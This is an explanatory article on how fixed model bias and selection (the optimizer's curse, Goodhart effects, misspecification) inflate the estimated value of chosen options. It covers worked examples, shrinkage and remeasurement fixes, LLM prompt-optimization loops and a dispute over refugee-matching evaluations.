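# Fixed model bias and errors selected by optimization: the optimizer's curse, misspecification and tempering

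## What is the difference between a fixed bias and an error picked out by choosing?

People who choose among many options can seldom observe what each one is worth, so they compare proxies, which are scores that stand in for what they want. A hospital picks a treatment by its effect in a trial, and a diner picks a restaurant by its rating. Statistics and decision theory study two ways in which proxies lead to bad choices. First, the model behind the score may be false, so that some error remains however much data anyone collects. Second, choosing the highest of many scores tends to pick out one that is too high, an effect that decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. For false models, some statisticians recommend tempering, which gives the data less weight in a Bayesian update than the ordinary rule does. It is hard to judge whether tempering also helps against errors caused by choosing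 without first separating the two kinds of error, and much writing on the subject conflates them.

Suppose a diner picks a restaurant from a ratings site. Let V(x) be the *true value* of restaurant x, meaning how good a meal there would really be for this diner, and let U(x) be its average rating, put on the same scale. U is the *proxy*. The *error* is

e(x) = U(x) − V(x),

which is positive where the site overrates the restaurant and negative where it underrates it.

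### Random error and fixed error

A place with nine reviews may owe part of its 4.8 stars to nine people who came on a good night. Nine other customers would have left a different average. But reviewers may also give stars for a harbour view, which this diner does not care about, and another ten thousand reviews from the same sort of customer would leave that part of the error where it was. To separate the parts, let U∞(x) be the rating that x would reach with unlimited reviews of the same kind. Then

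e(x) = [U(x) − U∞(x)] + [U∞(x) − V(x)].

The first bracket is the random error, which changes with each new dataset and shrinks as the dataset grows. The second is the fixed error, or bias.

Several fields make this division under different names. The JCGM, an international committee that issues guides on measurement, defines systematic error as the difference between the true value and the average of infinitely many repeated measurements, and random error as the rest of the total error. Yudkowsky's *Goodhart's Curse*, an essay on artificial intelligence, places a formal target T between a system's current estimate U and human values V. Experience brings U closer to T but does not close any gap between T and V. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives the usual version in learning theory, where estimation error comes from the finite sample and approximation error from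 the limits of the model class. It adds a third term for the error left when computation stops short of the best fit.

Fixed bias can easily be larger than random error. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India with figures from the country's vaccination portal for May to September 2021. The larger survey had a median sample of 25,000 and overstated uptake by 37% on average, compared with 2,700 and 14% for the smaller one. Adding more respondents of the same kind would have narrowed the confidence interval without reducing the bias.

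Many modern models shrink their estimates towards zero to avoid overfitting, which creates an awkward case. The resulting error has the same direction on every fresh sample of a given size, but it can fade as the sample grows, so it belongs to the first bracket even though it isn't random. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that this error can mislead a decision-maker much as a permanent bias does.

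### What a wrong model converges to

A model is *misspecified* when the truth lies outside the possibilities it allows, as when an analyst fits a straight line to a relationship that curves. With more data, the estimate still settles, but not on the truth. It usually settles on the *pseudo-true parameter*. For models fitted by maximum likelihood, *The Statistical Compass* (2026) defines this as the parameter whose distribution is closest to the true data distribution in KL divergence, a measure explained below. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the corresponding Bayesian result for a finite list of candidate parameters: under standard conditions, the posterior concentrates on the closest candidate, even if every candidate is false.

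But "closest" means closest on the data the analyst has. In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) consider a researcher who fits a logit model, a standard curve for yes-or-no outcomes, at a few observed values of a variable and wants to predict outcomes at two unobserved values. One natural weighting prioritizes a good fit where the data are most common. If the curve has the wrong shape, the pseudo-true answer at the two new values may be off by any amount, and no amount of data at the original values will reveal the error. They conclude that pseudo-true values are a sound basis for decisions only in special cases.

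### Error on average and error at the chosen option

Whether an error is random or fixed is a separate matter from where one measures it. The *reference distribution* is the distribution of options, or of data, on which the proxy was fitted and checked before any optimization; for the ratings site it might be all the restaurants in town. One can average e(x) over that distribution, or look only at e(x̂), where x̂ is the option with the highest score. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomized experiments, uses e(x̂) as one definition of the winner's curse, where it is the estimate for the selected treatment minus that treatment's true mean. The estimation and approximation errors of learning theory are averages over a whole population, so both can be tiny while the error at x̂ is large.

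Crossing the two contrasts gives four cases.

| | Averaged over the reference distribution | At the chosen option |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Every restaurant has nine reviews. Lucky and unlucky ratings roughly cancel across the town. | The top-rated restaurant happened to get nine generous reviewers. Fresh reviews would pull it down. |
| Fixed error | Reviewers reward harbour views. Few restaurants have one, so ratings across the town are nearly right. | The top-rated restaurant has the best view and ordinary food. Fresh reviews would confirm its place. |

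Researchers mix these cases up. Bastani and colleagues examined 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model from data and then used it to optimize a decision. Of these, 53 also used a fitted model to estimate how much the decision would gain. Twenty-five defended that estimate by pointing to the model's accuracy, which is an average over past data and may be a poor guide to its accuracy for the decision that the optimization picks. Four trained a second model on separate data, which deals with random error but not with a bias that both models share.

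### Five options

The average error is a poor guide, as a small example shows. Five options have the true values in the second column of the table. One proxy overrates every option by 2, and another overrates them by 2 on average but by different amounts. Nothing in the table is random, so more data would not change the errors.

| Option | True value V | Equal error | Score U | Uneven error | Score U |
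|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | +2 | **12** | +1 | 11 |
| B | 9 | +2 | 11 | 0 | 9 |
| C | 7 | +2 | 9 | +2 | 9 |
| D | 6 | +2 | 8 | +6 | **12** |
| E | 3 | +2 | 5 | +1 | 4 |
| Average | 7 | +2 | 9 | +2 | 9 |

With the equal error, A wins. Whoever chooses it expects 12 and gets 10, but no other option would have been better. With the uneven error, D wins, and it is worth only 6. The average error is 2 and the winning score is 12 in both cases, so nobody could tell the harmless proxy from the harmful one from those two figures alone.

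*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) makes the same point about leaderboards that rank AI models. If the judges raise every model's score by the same amount, the winner stays the same, and only a bias towards particular models can change it. Correcting the average error doesn't help either. If we subtract 2 from every score in the last column, the average error falls to zero, but D still wins and is still overrated, now by 4.

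*Valuing Winners* lists another measure of the winner's curse, the top score minus the value of the truly best option. This measure is 12 − 10 = 2 for both proxies, so it doesn't distinguish them. The error at the chosen option is 2 for the first proxy and 6 for the second, and the extra 4 is the value lost by choosing D instead of A.

D gets the +6 error in every round of data because the uneven errors are fixed. If they were random, another option would probably get it in the next round.

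### How to measure the strength of a search

Picking one of five is a weak search. *Search power* is how strongly a search favors high proxy scores, and its simplest measure is the number of options compared. *Best-of-n* means drawing n options independently from the reference distribution and keeping the one with the highest U. People often use it to improve language model output, where the options are candidate answers to the same prompt.

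The other usual measure is *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which expresses how far one probability distribution p has moved from another, q:

KL(p‖q) = the average of ln[p(x)/q(x)] over options x drawn from p.

Here q is the reference distribution and p is the distribution of the options that the search keeps. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the search changes nothing. A rule that picks at random from the better-scoring half of the options doubles the probability of each of them, which makes ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. (The pseudo-true parameter uses the same measure for another purpose, with the true data distribution as p and the model as q.)

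For best-of-n the usual formula is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Let u be the share of the reference distribution that scores below a given option. For a single random draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence of the second distribution from the first is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under the second, which equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. This is 0.19 nats for n = 2, 1.40 for n = 10 and 5.91 for n = 1,000, so going from ten draws to a thousand adds only about 4.5 nats.

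Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that the formula is exact if the scores have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution and no two options share a score. Otherwise it may be only an upper bound. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, disproved the common belief that it always holds exactly, using a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. There, best-of-n can at most return the better output every time, which gives a divergence of ln 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The gap is small when each output is so improbable that the n draws rarely include the same one twice.

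### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. Scott Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguishes four mechanisms behind it. Causal and adversarial Goodhart involve interventions and opponents, respectively. Regressional and extremal Goodhart can arise from selection alone, and Garrabrant illustrates both with height as a proxy for basketball skill.

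*Regressional Goodhart* means that selecting for a high proxy score also selects for the score's error. If the proxy score U equals the true value V plus noise, an option with a very high U probably has a high V but also a lot of noise, so V will tend to be lower than U. In Garrabrant's example, height helps in basketball, but the best player is only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably be worse.

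*Extremal Goodhart* means that selecting for extreme values of a proxy leads to rare cases where its usual relation to the true value no longer holds. For example, height usually goes with basketball ability, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 8′11″ because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball at all.

Garrabrant notes that under regressional Goodhart alone, the option with the highest score is still the best bet, though not as good as its score suggests. Under extremal Goodhart, it can be among the worst. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional kind is therefore not Goodhart's law, because height still predicts basketball skill just as well among seven-footers, and the shortfall is only what any imperfect correlation produces. This seems a fair complaint about the name, but anyone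 who takes the winning score at face value will still overestimate the option.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, give more formal definitions, in which the chooser keeps every state whose score clears some threshold. In the regressional case, the score is the true value plus a normally distributed error. They divide the extremal case into *change in regime* and *model insufficiency*. In a change in regime, the relation itself differs beyond some point, as the relation between height and wind speed does above the atmospheric boundary layer. In model insufficiency, the proxy comes from a simplified model that is accurate enough where people observed it, but selection makes its misspecification harmful. For example, an analyst might fit a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the observed range, and then select options far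 outside that range, where those terms dominate.

Fixed errors can produce both regressional and extremal Goodhart, so the two types don't correspond to random and fixed error. Harbour views that are unrelated to the quality of a restaurant's food produce a regressional shortfall just as lucky reviewers do, even though the views are permanent. Extremal Goodhart requires no noise. In an earlier post, *The Three Levels of Goodhart’s Curse*, Garrabrant lets U be a whole number from 0 to 1,000, all equally likely, and V the remainder when U is divided by 1,000. U and V agree except when U is 1,000 and V is 0. The average error over all the options is about 1. Best-of-10 picks the worthless option about 1% of the time, and best-of-1,000 picks it about 63% of the time.

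An analyst who tested that proxy on an ordinary sample would find it close to perfect, and a larger sample would barely change the result. The case for tempering concerns models with fixed errors, and this proxy's error is fixed. But nearly all the harm comes from one point, which hardly matters until someone searches for the maximum. This raises the question of whether an argument built for fixed misspecification also applies to options selected at the extremes.

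## How does disappointment grow with the number of options compared?

Even if the scores contain only random error and are unbiased, meaning that U(x) would average V(x) over many repeated assessments, the option with the highest score will on average be worth less than its score. Smith and Winkler (2006) proved this in *The Optimizer's Curse* and named the effect. They had in mind decision analysts, who estimate the value of each of a client's options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Harrison and March had written about the pattern in 1984, and Smith and Winkler took from them the term *postdecision surprise* for the gap between a decision's outcome and what the decision-maker expected.

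Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a proof that takes only a few lines. Let i* be the option with the highest score and i′ the option that is truly best. Then

U(i*) − V(i*) ≥ U(i*) − V(i′) ≥ U(i′) − V(i′).

The first step holds because no option is worth more than i′, and the second because no option scores higher than i*. Over many repetitions of the assessment, with the true values held fixed, the right-hand side averages zero because i′ doesn't depend on the scores and its score is unbiased. The left-hand side is the disappointment, so the average disappointment is at least zero. It is exactly zero only if a truly best option scores highest every time.

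The proof does not require the errors to be normal, independent or equally large, and only the truly best option's score has to be unbiased.

### The size of the overestimate

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, all worth zero, whose scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three scores averages 0.85. Since the chosen option is worth zero, the average disappointment is also 0.85.

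For n options, write mₙ for the expected largest of n standard normal draws. With φ and Φ as the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal, *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact formula, which for the largest draw becomes

mₙ = n ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz.

For large n this is roughly √(2 ln n), though the approximation runs high, especially for short lists.

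| Options compared (n) | Expected overestimate mₙ | √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

The overestimate is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors. It keeps growing as options are added, but slowly, because large normal errors are rare. It is about 1.5 standard deviations with ten options and about 3.2 with 1,000. When an auctioned item is worth the same to everyone and the highest estimate wins, the winner tends to overpay, and this problem also gets worse with more bidders. Arbuzov cites a review in which groups of three or four bidders earned part of the predicted profit, while groups of six or seven lost money.

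Errors that the options share cause less disappointment. An analyst who compares ways of developing an oil field may use one estimate of the oil in place for all of them, and a mistake in that estimate shifts every score in the same direction. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, each equally likely to score one unit too high or one unit too low. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, so the winner is overrated by half a unit on average. If the errors always agree, the average disappointment is zero.

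The curse also weakens when the options are clearly different, because the best one then usually has the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, but a mistake in the simulation made the disappointment shrink too quickly as Δ grew. Their 2007 correction replaced the figures. When Δ equals one standard deviation of the errors, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first published. When Δ equals two standard deviations, the best option has the highest estimate 92% of the time and the expected disappointment is still 0.21, not 0.05. The wrong numbers still appear in places such as Ben-Haim's notes.

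### Disappointment without harm

In most searches the options do differ, and a high score is partly noise and partly merit. Suppose the true values are normally distributed with mean μ, and the errors are normal, independent of the true values and equally large for every option. The *reliability* of the scores is the share of their variance that comes from true quality:

λ = Var(V) / Var(U).

At λ = 1 the scores contain no error, and at λ = 0 they contain nothing else. An option with score U is worth, on average,

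E[V | U] = μ + λ(U − μ).

If the scores have standard deviation σ, the winning score averages μ + σmₙ. Arbuzov substitutes this into the formula above and finds that the winner's true value averages μ + λσmₙ, so its score overstates its true value by (1 − λ)σmₙ on average. The true value and the overstatement both grow with mₙ. The next table uses λ = 0.5, μ = 0 and σ = 1.

| Options compared | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value of the best option |
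|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 2.29 |

Someone who takes the winning score at face value is disappointed by 0.42 after comparing three options and by 1.62 after comparing a thousand. But the option chosen from a thousand is still almost four times as far above average as the one chosen from three. The loss caused by noise is the difference between the last two columns, because a chooser with perfect information would have taken the truly best option. At n = 1,000 this loss is 0.67, less than half of the disappointment.

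As with regressional Goodhart generally, the option with the highest score is still the best bet. Gelman (2026), in a blog post also titled *The optimizer's curse*, makes this point about decision trees, in which someone chooses between two options in each of many situations. Taking the option with the higher estimate every time is sound, but adding up the estimates of the chosen options is not, because each tends to be too high and this bias doesn't average out across situations. The disappointment is largest when the options are equally good, even though any other choice would have been just as good.

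These results depend on their assumptions. With heavy-tailed errors, for example, the gain from searching further can disappear. The errors must also be about equally large across options, since otherwise a search favors the options that are hardest to measure. In a simulation by Arbuzov, ten bidders estimate the value of the same item with errors whose standard deviations range from 0.2 to 1.1. The most precise bidder wins 0.85% of the contests and the least precise wins 20.5%.

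A reader's comment under the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* shows how this can lead to a bad choice. Ten boxes of gold coins are each marked with an estimate of their contents. One is marked 50, and that estimate is exact. The estimates on the other nine range from 36 to 60 and may be off by up to 19 coins in either direction. All nine actually hold 45 coins. Someone who takes the box marked 60 is disappointed, because it holds 15 coins fewer than estimated, and is also harmed by the choice, because the box marked 50 holds five more.

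### Two ways to repair the estimate

The simplest fix is to measure the winner again. If a restaurant came first based on nine reviews, nine new reviews from other customers had no effect on its ranking, so their average is an unbiased estimate of the long-run average rating from the same kind of reviewer. Remeasuring does not remove a bias that all such reviewers share. It also works only if the new reviews aren't used to choose the restaurant. If the diner collects new reviews for the top five restaurants and then picks the one that does best, the curse returns on a smaller scale.

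When nobody can collect new data, the method in *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2021) uses the original data to construct estimates that, given which option won, are as likely to be too high as too low.

The other repair is *shrinkage*, which pulls each score towards what the chooser would have expected before seeing it. Smith and Winkler recommend doing this with Bayes' rule. The chooser specifies a prior distribution for the true values and a distribution for the errors, then ranks the options by their posterior means. When both distributions are normal, this replaces each score U with μ + λ(U − μ), the expected true value given the score.

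If the prior and the error distribution are correct, the expected disappointment relative to the posterior mean is zero. Let W(x) be the posterior mean of V(x), given all the scores. The scores determine which option i* the chooser takes, so the expected true value of that option, given the scores, is W(i*). This holds for every set of scores, so it also holds on average. The result doesn't depend on the number of options or the rule for choosing, as long as the rule uses only the scores.

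This is consistent with the proof that disappointment is unavoidable, because that proof assumes estimates that are unbiased given the true values, and posterior means are not. They are systematically too low for truly exceptional options, but they are right on average given the scores, which are what the chooser knows.

Shrinkage lowers every expectation without changing the ranking when the errors are equally large, but it can change the choice when they are not. Suppose boxes like those in the example hold 45 coins on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The errors on the nine uncertain boxes have a standard deviation of about 8, so their reliability is about 0.27. The estimate for the box marked 60 then shrinks to about 49 coins, which is less than the 50 in the box whose count is exact.

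Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* asked where such a prior would come from, and one worried that the correction might just hide old mistakes. Ben-Haim asks the same question and offers a rule that needs no probabilities. The chooser sets a minimum acceptable value v and takes the option with the largest (U − v)/s, where U is the option's estimated value and s is the scale of its error. This is the option whose estimate could be furthest off, relative to its usual error, and still leave an acceptable result. The rule avoids a prior, but the choice now depends on v. A chooser who needs at least 45 coins takes the exact box, and one who insists on 55 takes the box marked 60.

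### A prior that is wrong

If the assumed reliability is wrong, shrinkage removes only part of the overstatement. Suppose the true reliability is 0.5, the chooser believes it is 0.8, the scores have variance 1, and everything else is correct. The chooser expects the winner to be worth μ + 0.8mₙ, and it is actually worth μ + 0.5mₙ. The leftover overstatement is

(0.8 − 0.5)mₙ = 0.3mₙ,

which is about 0.25 at n = 3, 0.75 at n = 100 and 0.97 at n = 1,000. The chooser makes the same mistake in each case, and it costs nearly four times as much in the largest search as in the smallest. Shrinking by the wrong amount is still better than not shrinking at all, which would leave an overstatement of 1.62 at n = 1,000.

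The ranking stays correct here, but the remaining error can still lead to a bad decision when the winner is compared with an option outside the search. Suppose μ is zero and the chooser could instead take an option known to be worth 1.5. After a search through three options, the winner's shrunken estimate averages 0.68, so the chooser will usually take the known option. After a search through a hundred, the estimate averages 2.0, so the chooser will usually take the winner, even though it is worth only 1.25 on average.

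If the chooser has the right reliability but the wrong prior mean, believing the options average μ′ when they really average μ, the leftover error is (1 − λ)(μ′ − μ) at every n. So in a large search, it is more important to get the reliability right than the average.

Scoring every option twice and taking the correlation between the two rounds can overestimate reliability. The method works if the errors in the two rounds are independent. But suppose that true quality makes up 0.5 of the variance, a fixed bias that differs between options makes up 0.3, and random noise makes up the remaining 0.2. The fixed bias is the same in both rounds, so the correlation is 0.8 rather than 0.5. Arbuzov makes a similar point about review panels, where a bias common to two panels raises their agreement while making both less accurate. A fixed error can therefore produce the mistaken prior in the calculation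 above, and more rounds of scoring won't reveal it.

### The curse in self-improvement loops

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model is given its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop scores these on the same set of test questions every round and adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction. Hu and Tang also scored instructions on 600 questions that played no part in the choice, which gives a good estimate of V.

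They fixed the hypotheses of their main study in writing before the first run. The study used two small Qwen models and three tasks: sorting questions by the type of answer they seek (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers (Banking77) and solving grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K). They ran each of four combinations of model and task eight times, with 20 rounds per run. When 16 questions were used to choose the instruction, the final instruction's score exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

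The theory predicts a drop of roughly this size. Sixteen times as many questions cut the error variance by a factor of 16, so the overstatement (1 − λ)σmₙ should fall by a factor of between 4 (if the candidates are equally good) and 16 (if nearly all the variation is real). In the four settings it fell by factors of about 4 to 13. However, the formula describes a single choice on fresh questions, and these loops made many choices on the same questions.

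Hu and Tang tested a version of the formula more directly on the first round, before any reuse. Their version accounts for the loop adopting only instructions that appear to be improvements, which increases the overstatement when most proposals are harmful. With 16 questions, scores overstated the gains of instructions adopted in the first round by 9.1 points on average, close to the predicted 9.0. Predictions for single settings were often several points off. Instructions adopted later had to beat a current instruction that earlier rounds had already selected, and scores overstated their gains by 5.2 points, compared with a predicted 9.7. Hu and Tang suggest that the overstatement was smaller because luck had already inflated the current instruction's score, which set a stricter threshold for later candidates.

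The loops' real gains varied by task. On TREC, the smaller model gained 13.7 points of held-out accuracy when selecting on 16 questions, even though its selection score and held-out accuracy differed by 17 points. On Banking77, the selection score rose by 12.5 points but held-out accuracy did not improve.

The study also covers longer searches by GEPA, an existing tool that evolves instructions and returns the one with the best validation score. On TREC, with 16 validation questions, the reported gain after 1,000 evaluations was 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. In a further set of runs with 2,250 evaluations, by which time GEPA had collected 91 candidate programs, the reported gain was 45.0 points and the real gain was 18.5. The extra search raised the reported gain without improving the program. The longer runs overstated the gain by 26.5 points, nearly double the formula's 14.1,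 probably because GEPA had already used the validation questions to decide which candidates to keep.

Both repairs made the loops' reports of their own progress more accurate. Across 151 runs with 16 selection questions, the reports were 10.8 points too high on average. Scoring the first and the current instruction on 64 fresh questions removed the bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still about as large as the average real gain. Shrinkage needed no extra questions and cut the average bias to 0.7 points, but it cut the typical error only to 10.7. The average bias of the shrunken estimates ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points across individual settings. Hu and Tang had the loops estimate reliability by comparing candidates within a round, which can't detect an error that raises or lowers all the candidates' scores together.

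Using a prior to decide which rewrites to adopt worked less well. Hu and Tang estimated the prior from pilot runs and let the loops adopt a rewrite only if its posterior mean gain was positive. Over whole runs with 16 questions, these loops finished 2.1 points below those that took the best score, a difference that could be due to chance. On GSM8K, where the prior came from a single pilot run, they finished 5.7 points below.

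## Can an optimizer exploit a bias that never changes?

When scores are noisy but unbiased, the top-scoring option is overestimated because of luck, and fresh data would reveal this. A fixed error would not show up in any amount of fresh data of the same kind, and it can lead to much larger losses. Bastani and colleagues demonstrate this with an example that has no noise and unlimited data, so the only source of error is the model's form.

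### A straight line fitted to a peak

A decision-maker can set a treatment t, such as a dose, anywhere between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises in a straight line from 0 to a peak of y_max at t = t₀, then falls in a straight line back to 0 at t = 1:

V(t) = y_max·t/t₀ for t ≤ t₀,

V(t) = y_max·(1 − t)/(1 − t₀) for t > t₀.

The past data cover the whole range evenly and record every outcome exactly. An analyst fits a line through the origin, U(t) = βt, by least squares, which gives

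β = (average of t·V(t)) / (average of t²).

The average of t² is 1/3. The rising part of the curve contributes y_max·t₀²/3 to the average of t·V(t), and the falling part contributes y_max·[(1 − t₀)/2 − (1 − t₀)²/3]. These add up to y_max·(1 + t₀)/6, so

β = (1 + t₀)·y_max/2.

The slope is positive, so t = 1 has the highest score. Its predicted outcome is (1 + t₀)·y_max/2 and its true outcome is 0, so the entire prediction is error.

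With t₀ = 0.9 and y_max = 1, the slope is 0.95. The analyst picks t = 1, expects an outcome of 0.95 and gets 0, while t = 0.9 would have given 1. Yet the mean squared error over the past data is (y_max² − β²)/3, or only 0.0325. Predictions average 0.475 and true outcomes average 0.5, so the line slightly underrates treatments on average. It overrates only those above about 0.913, which make up less than 9% of the range but include the analyst's choice.

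The outcomes have a variance of only 1/12, so a mean squared error of 0.0325 means the line leaves 39% of that variance unexplained. Anyone who plotted the data would see the drop. But as the peak moves closer to 1, the fit becomes nearly perfect and the error at the chosen treatment grows slightly.

| Position of the peak (t₀) | Predicted outcome at t = 1 | True outcome at t = 1 | Mean squared error | Variance explained |
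|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0325 | 61% |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0 | 0.0033 | 96% |
| 0.999 | 0.9995 | 0 | 0.0003 | 99.6% |

Bastani and colleagues concede that such a sudden drop is unlikely in practice. They needed it because their example has a single variable. With many variables, past data are sparse for most combinations of their values, and a model can be badly wrong about some combinations with little effect on its average accuracy.

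The damage depends on how many treatments the analyst compares. If the analyst draws n treatments at random from the range and keeps the one with the highest score, that is always the one with the largest t. For t₀ = 0.9 and y_max = 1, its true outcome averages 10·(1 − 0.9ⁿ)/(n + 1).

| Treatments compared (n) | Winner's average score | Winner's average true outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
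| 4 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

With normal, equally large errors, the winner's true value kept rising as the search grew, though more slowly than its score. Here the true value rises until n = 4 and then falls towards zero. This is an example of extremal Goodhart, because a higher t goes with a better outcome over nine-tenths of the range but a worse one over the remaining tenth.

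### Why a second sample does not help

Some analysts split their data, choose a treatment using a model fitted to one half, and evaluate the choice using a second model fitted to the other half. In this example both halves produce the same line, so the second model also predicts 0.95 at t = 1.

Bastani and colleagues give a general formula for decisions tailored to individuals. Let π be a rule that assigns the option π(x) to a person with characteristics x, and let e(x, t) be the model's error for that person under option t. In a *model-based evaluation*, the analyst averages the model's predictions for the options that the rule assigns. If the rule and the evaluating model come from separate samples, the result is too high by

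bias = the average of e(X, π(X)) over people X.

This average includes only the errors for the assigned options, whereas the usual accuracy test covers the options people received in the past.

The alternative is to use real outcomes. If past assignments were random, with known probabilities, some people will have received by chance the option the new rule would give them. *Inverse probability weighting* (IPW) uses only those people's outcomes, with no predictions, and weights each outcome by 1/p, where p was the probability of that assignment. For the peaked line, a similar check would be to compare its prediction for t above 0.99, about 0.945, with the average outcome of past cases in that range, 0.05.

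IPW estimates become very noisy when there are many options, because few people happen to have received the recommended one. *Augmented IPW* starts from the model's predictions and corrects them using the errors observed in the matching cases. If the assignment probabilities are known and a separate sample is used for evaluation, the estimate is unbiased even if the model is badly wrong, though a bad model widens the confidence interval.

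Both methods assume that the recorded outcome is what the chooser cares about, so they would not correct restaurant ratings that reward harbour views.

### A bias caused by regularization

A more flexible model could fit the peak, which is why analysts often use methods such as random forests. But flexible models need *regularization*, such as shrinking estimates towards zero. Bastani and colleagues show that regularization can create the same problem even when the model could represent the true relationship.

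In their example, refugees can go to location A or location B. Each person has one characteristic x, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a person's expected outcome is bx in either place, where b is positive, so no assignment can improve the average outcome. The model has one coefficient for x and another for an extra effect of x at B, and their correct values are b and 0. But in the past almost everyone went to B, where the prediction depends only on the sum of the two coefficients.

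The analyst uses ridge regression, which penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients. Splitting b into two halves gives a penalty proportional to b²/2, compared with b² for the correct values, so each fitted coefficient is close to b/2. Predictions at B are then right, but the prediction at A is bx/2 instead of bx. A therefore looks better than B for anyone with a negative x, and the optimized rule sends these people to A. The model predicts an average gain of b/(2√(2π)), or about 0.2b, but the true gain is zero.

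A second sample would produce nearly the same split and confirm the gain. The model's average error is also low, because its mistakes are about a location where few people went.

Like other errors from shrinkage, this bias could fade with more data, but in the formal result A becomes rarer as the sample grows, so the bias persists. This setup is artificial, but real datasets often contain options that few people have received.

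### The dispute over refugee matching

In the *Management Science* survey, 53 of the 55 papers used model-based evaluation. Bastani and colleagues screened 875 papers from 2015 to 2024 with a language model, then read the 111 most promising themselves. They looked for papers that advertised an improvement from an optimized decision, so the result can't be generalized to the rest of the journal.

Of the 53 papers, 35 evaluated the decision with the same model that produced it. Nineteen pointed to the stability of their estimates, although the peaked line is perfectly stable too. Nine reported a confidence interval for the improvement, but none of the intervals accounted for the optimization. Five papers tried to correct for the winner's curse. Three of those used robust optimization, which guards against uncertain parameters but assumes that the form of the model is right.

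Bastani and colleagues simulated refugee resettlement in the United States to see how large the false gains could be in a realistic case. In 2018, Bansak and co-authors had proposed assigning refugees to the places where a model predicts the best chance of employment. Published estimates of the improvement from such methods range from 22% to 75%. The simulation copied the main features of the American data, including 43 locations of unequal size. Each person's chance of finding work was the average of a personal effect and a location effect. Because every location was full, moving people around could not change the expected number with jobs.

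They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, used them to assign 1,000 others and repeated the evaluation 250 times. When the model-based evaluation used gradient-boosted trees, the method of the 2018 paper, the estimated gains were around 60%. Two other types of model produced smaller false gains, but the ranking of the three changed in other versions of the simulation. Retraining the models on resampled data, another common check, reduced the trees' false gain but left it large, and it did not help with a regularized logit model. IPW was right on average, but its estimates varied too much to be useful.

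The simulation shows that the method can report a large gain where none exists, but not that the gains in the real data were false. Bastani and colleagues sent their critique to the 2018 team before posting it, and Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) replied in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. They evaluated the original assignments and some newer ones with IPW and augmented IPW, which they could do because historical placements were close to random. The table gives four of their ten comparisons, in percentage points of employment over a baseline of about 34%. Pooling means treating the smallest locations as one, which makes the estimates less noisy.

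| Data | Model-based gain | IPW gain | 95% interval for IPW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data and models | 13.2 | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 |
| Original, small locations pooled | 12.5 | 17.7 | 4.2 to 31.1 |
| Arrivals in 2016, newer models | 8.4 | 4.3 | −7.0 to 15.7 |
| Arrivals in 2016, small locations pooled | 7.8 | 1.6 | −7.7 to 10.9 |

IPW gave a higher figure than the model in six of the ten comparisons and a lower one in four. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original results. The estimates show no sign of systematic exaggeration, but the intervals are too wide to rule it out. On the original data without pooling, they include everything from no gain to twice the reported gain.

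They also suggest that the curse may be absent because regularization flattened the predicted differences between locations, so that the model found good matches but understated their benefit. If so, regularization worked in the opposite direction from the ridge example. Its effect on an optimized choice depends on the details, so an analyst cannot assume that it makes the estimate cautious.

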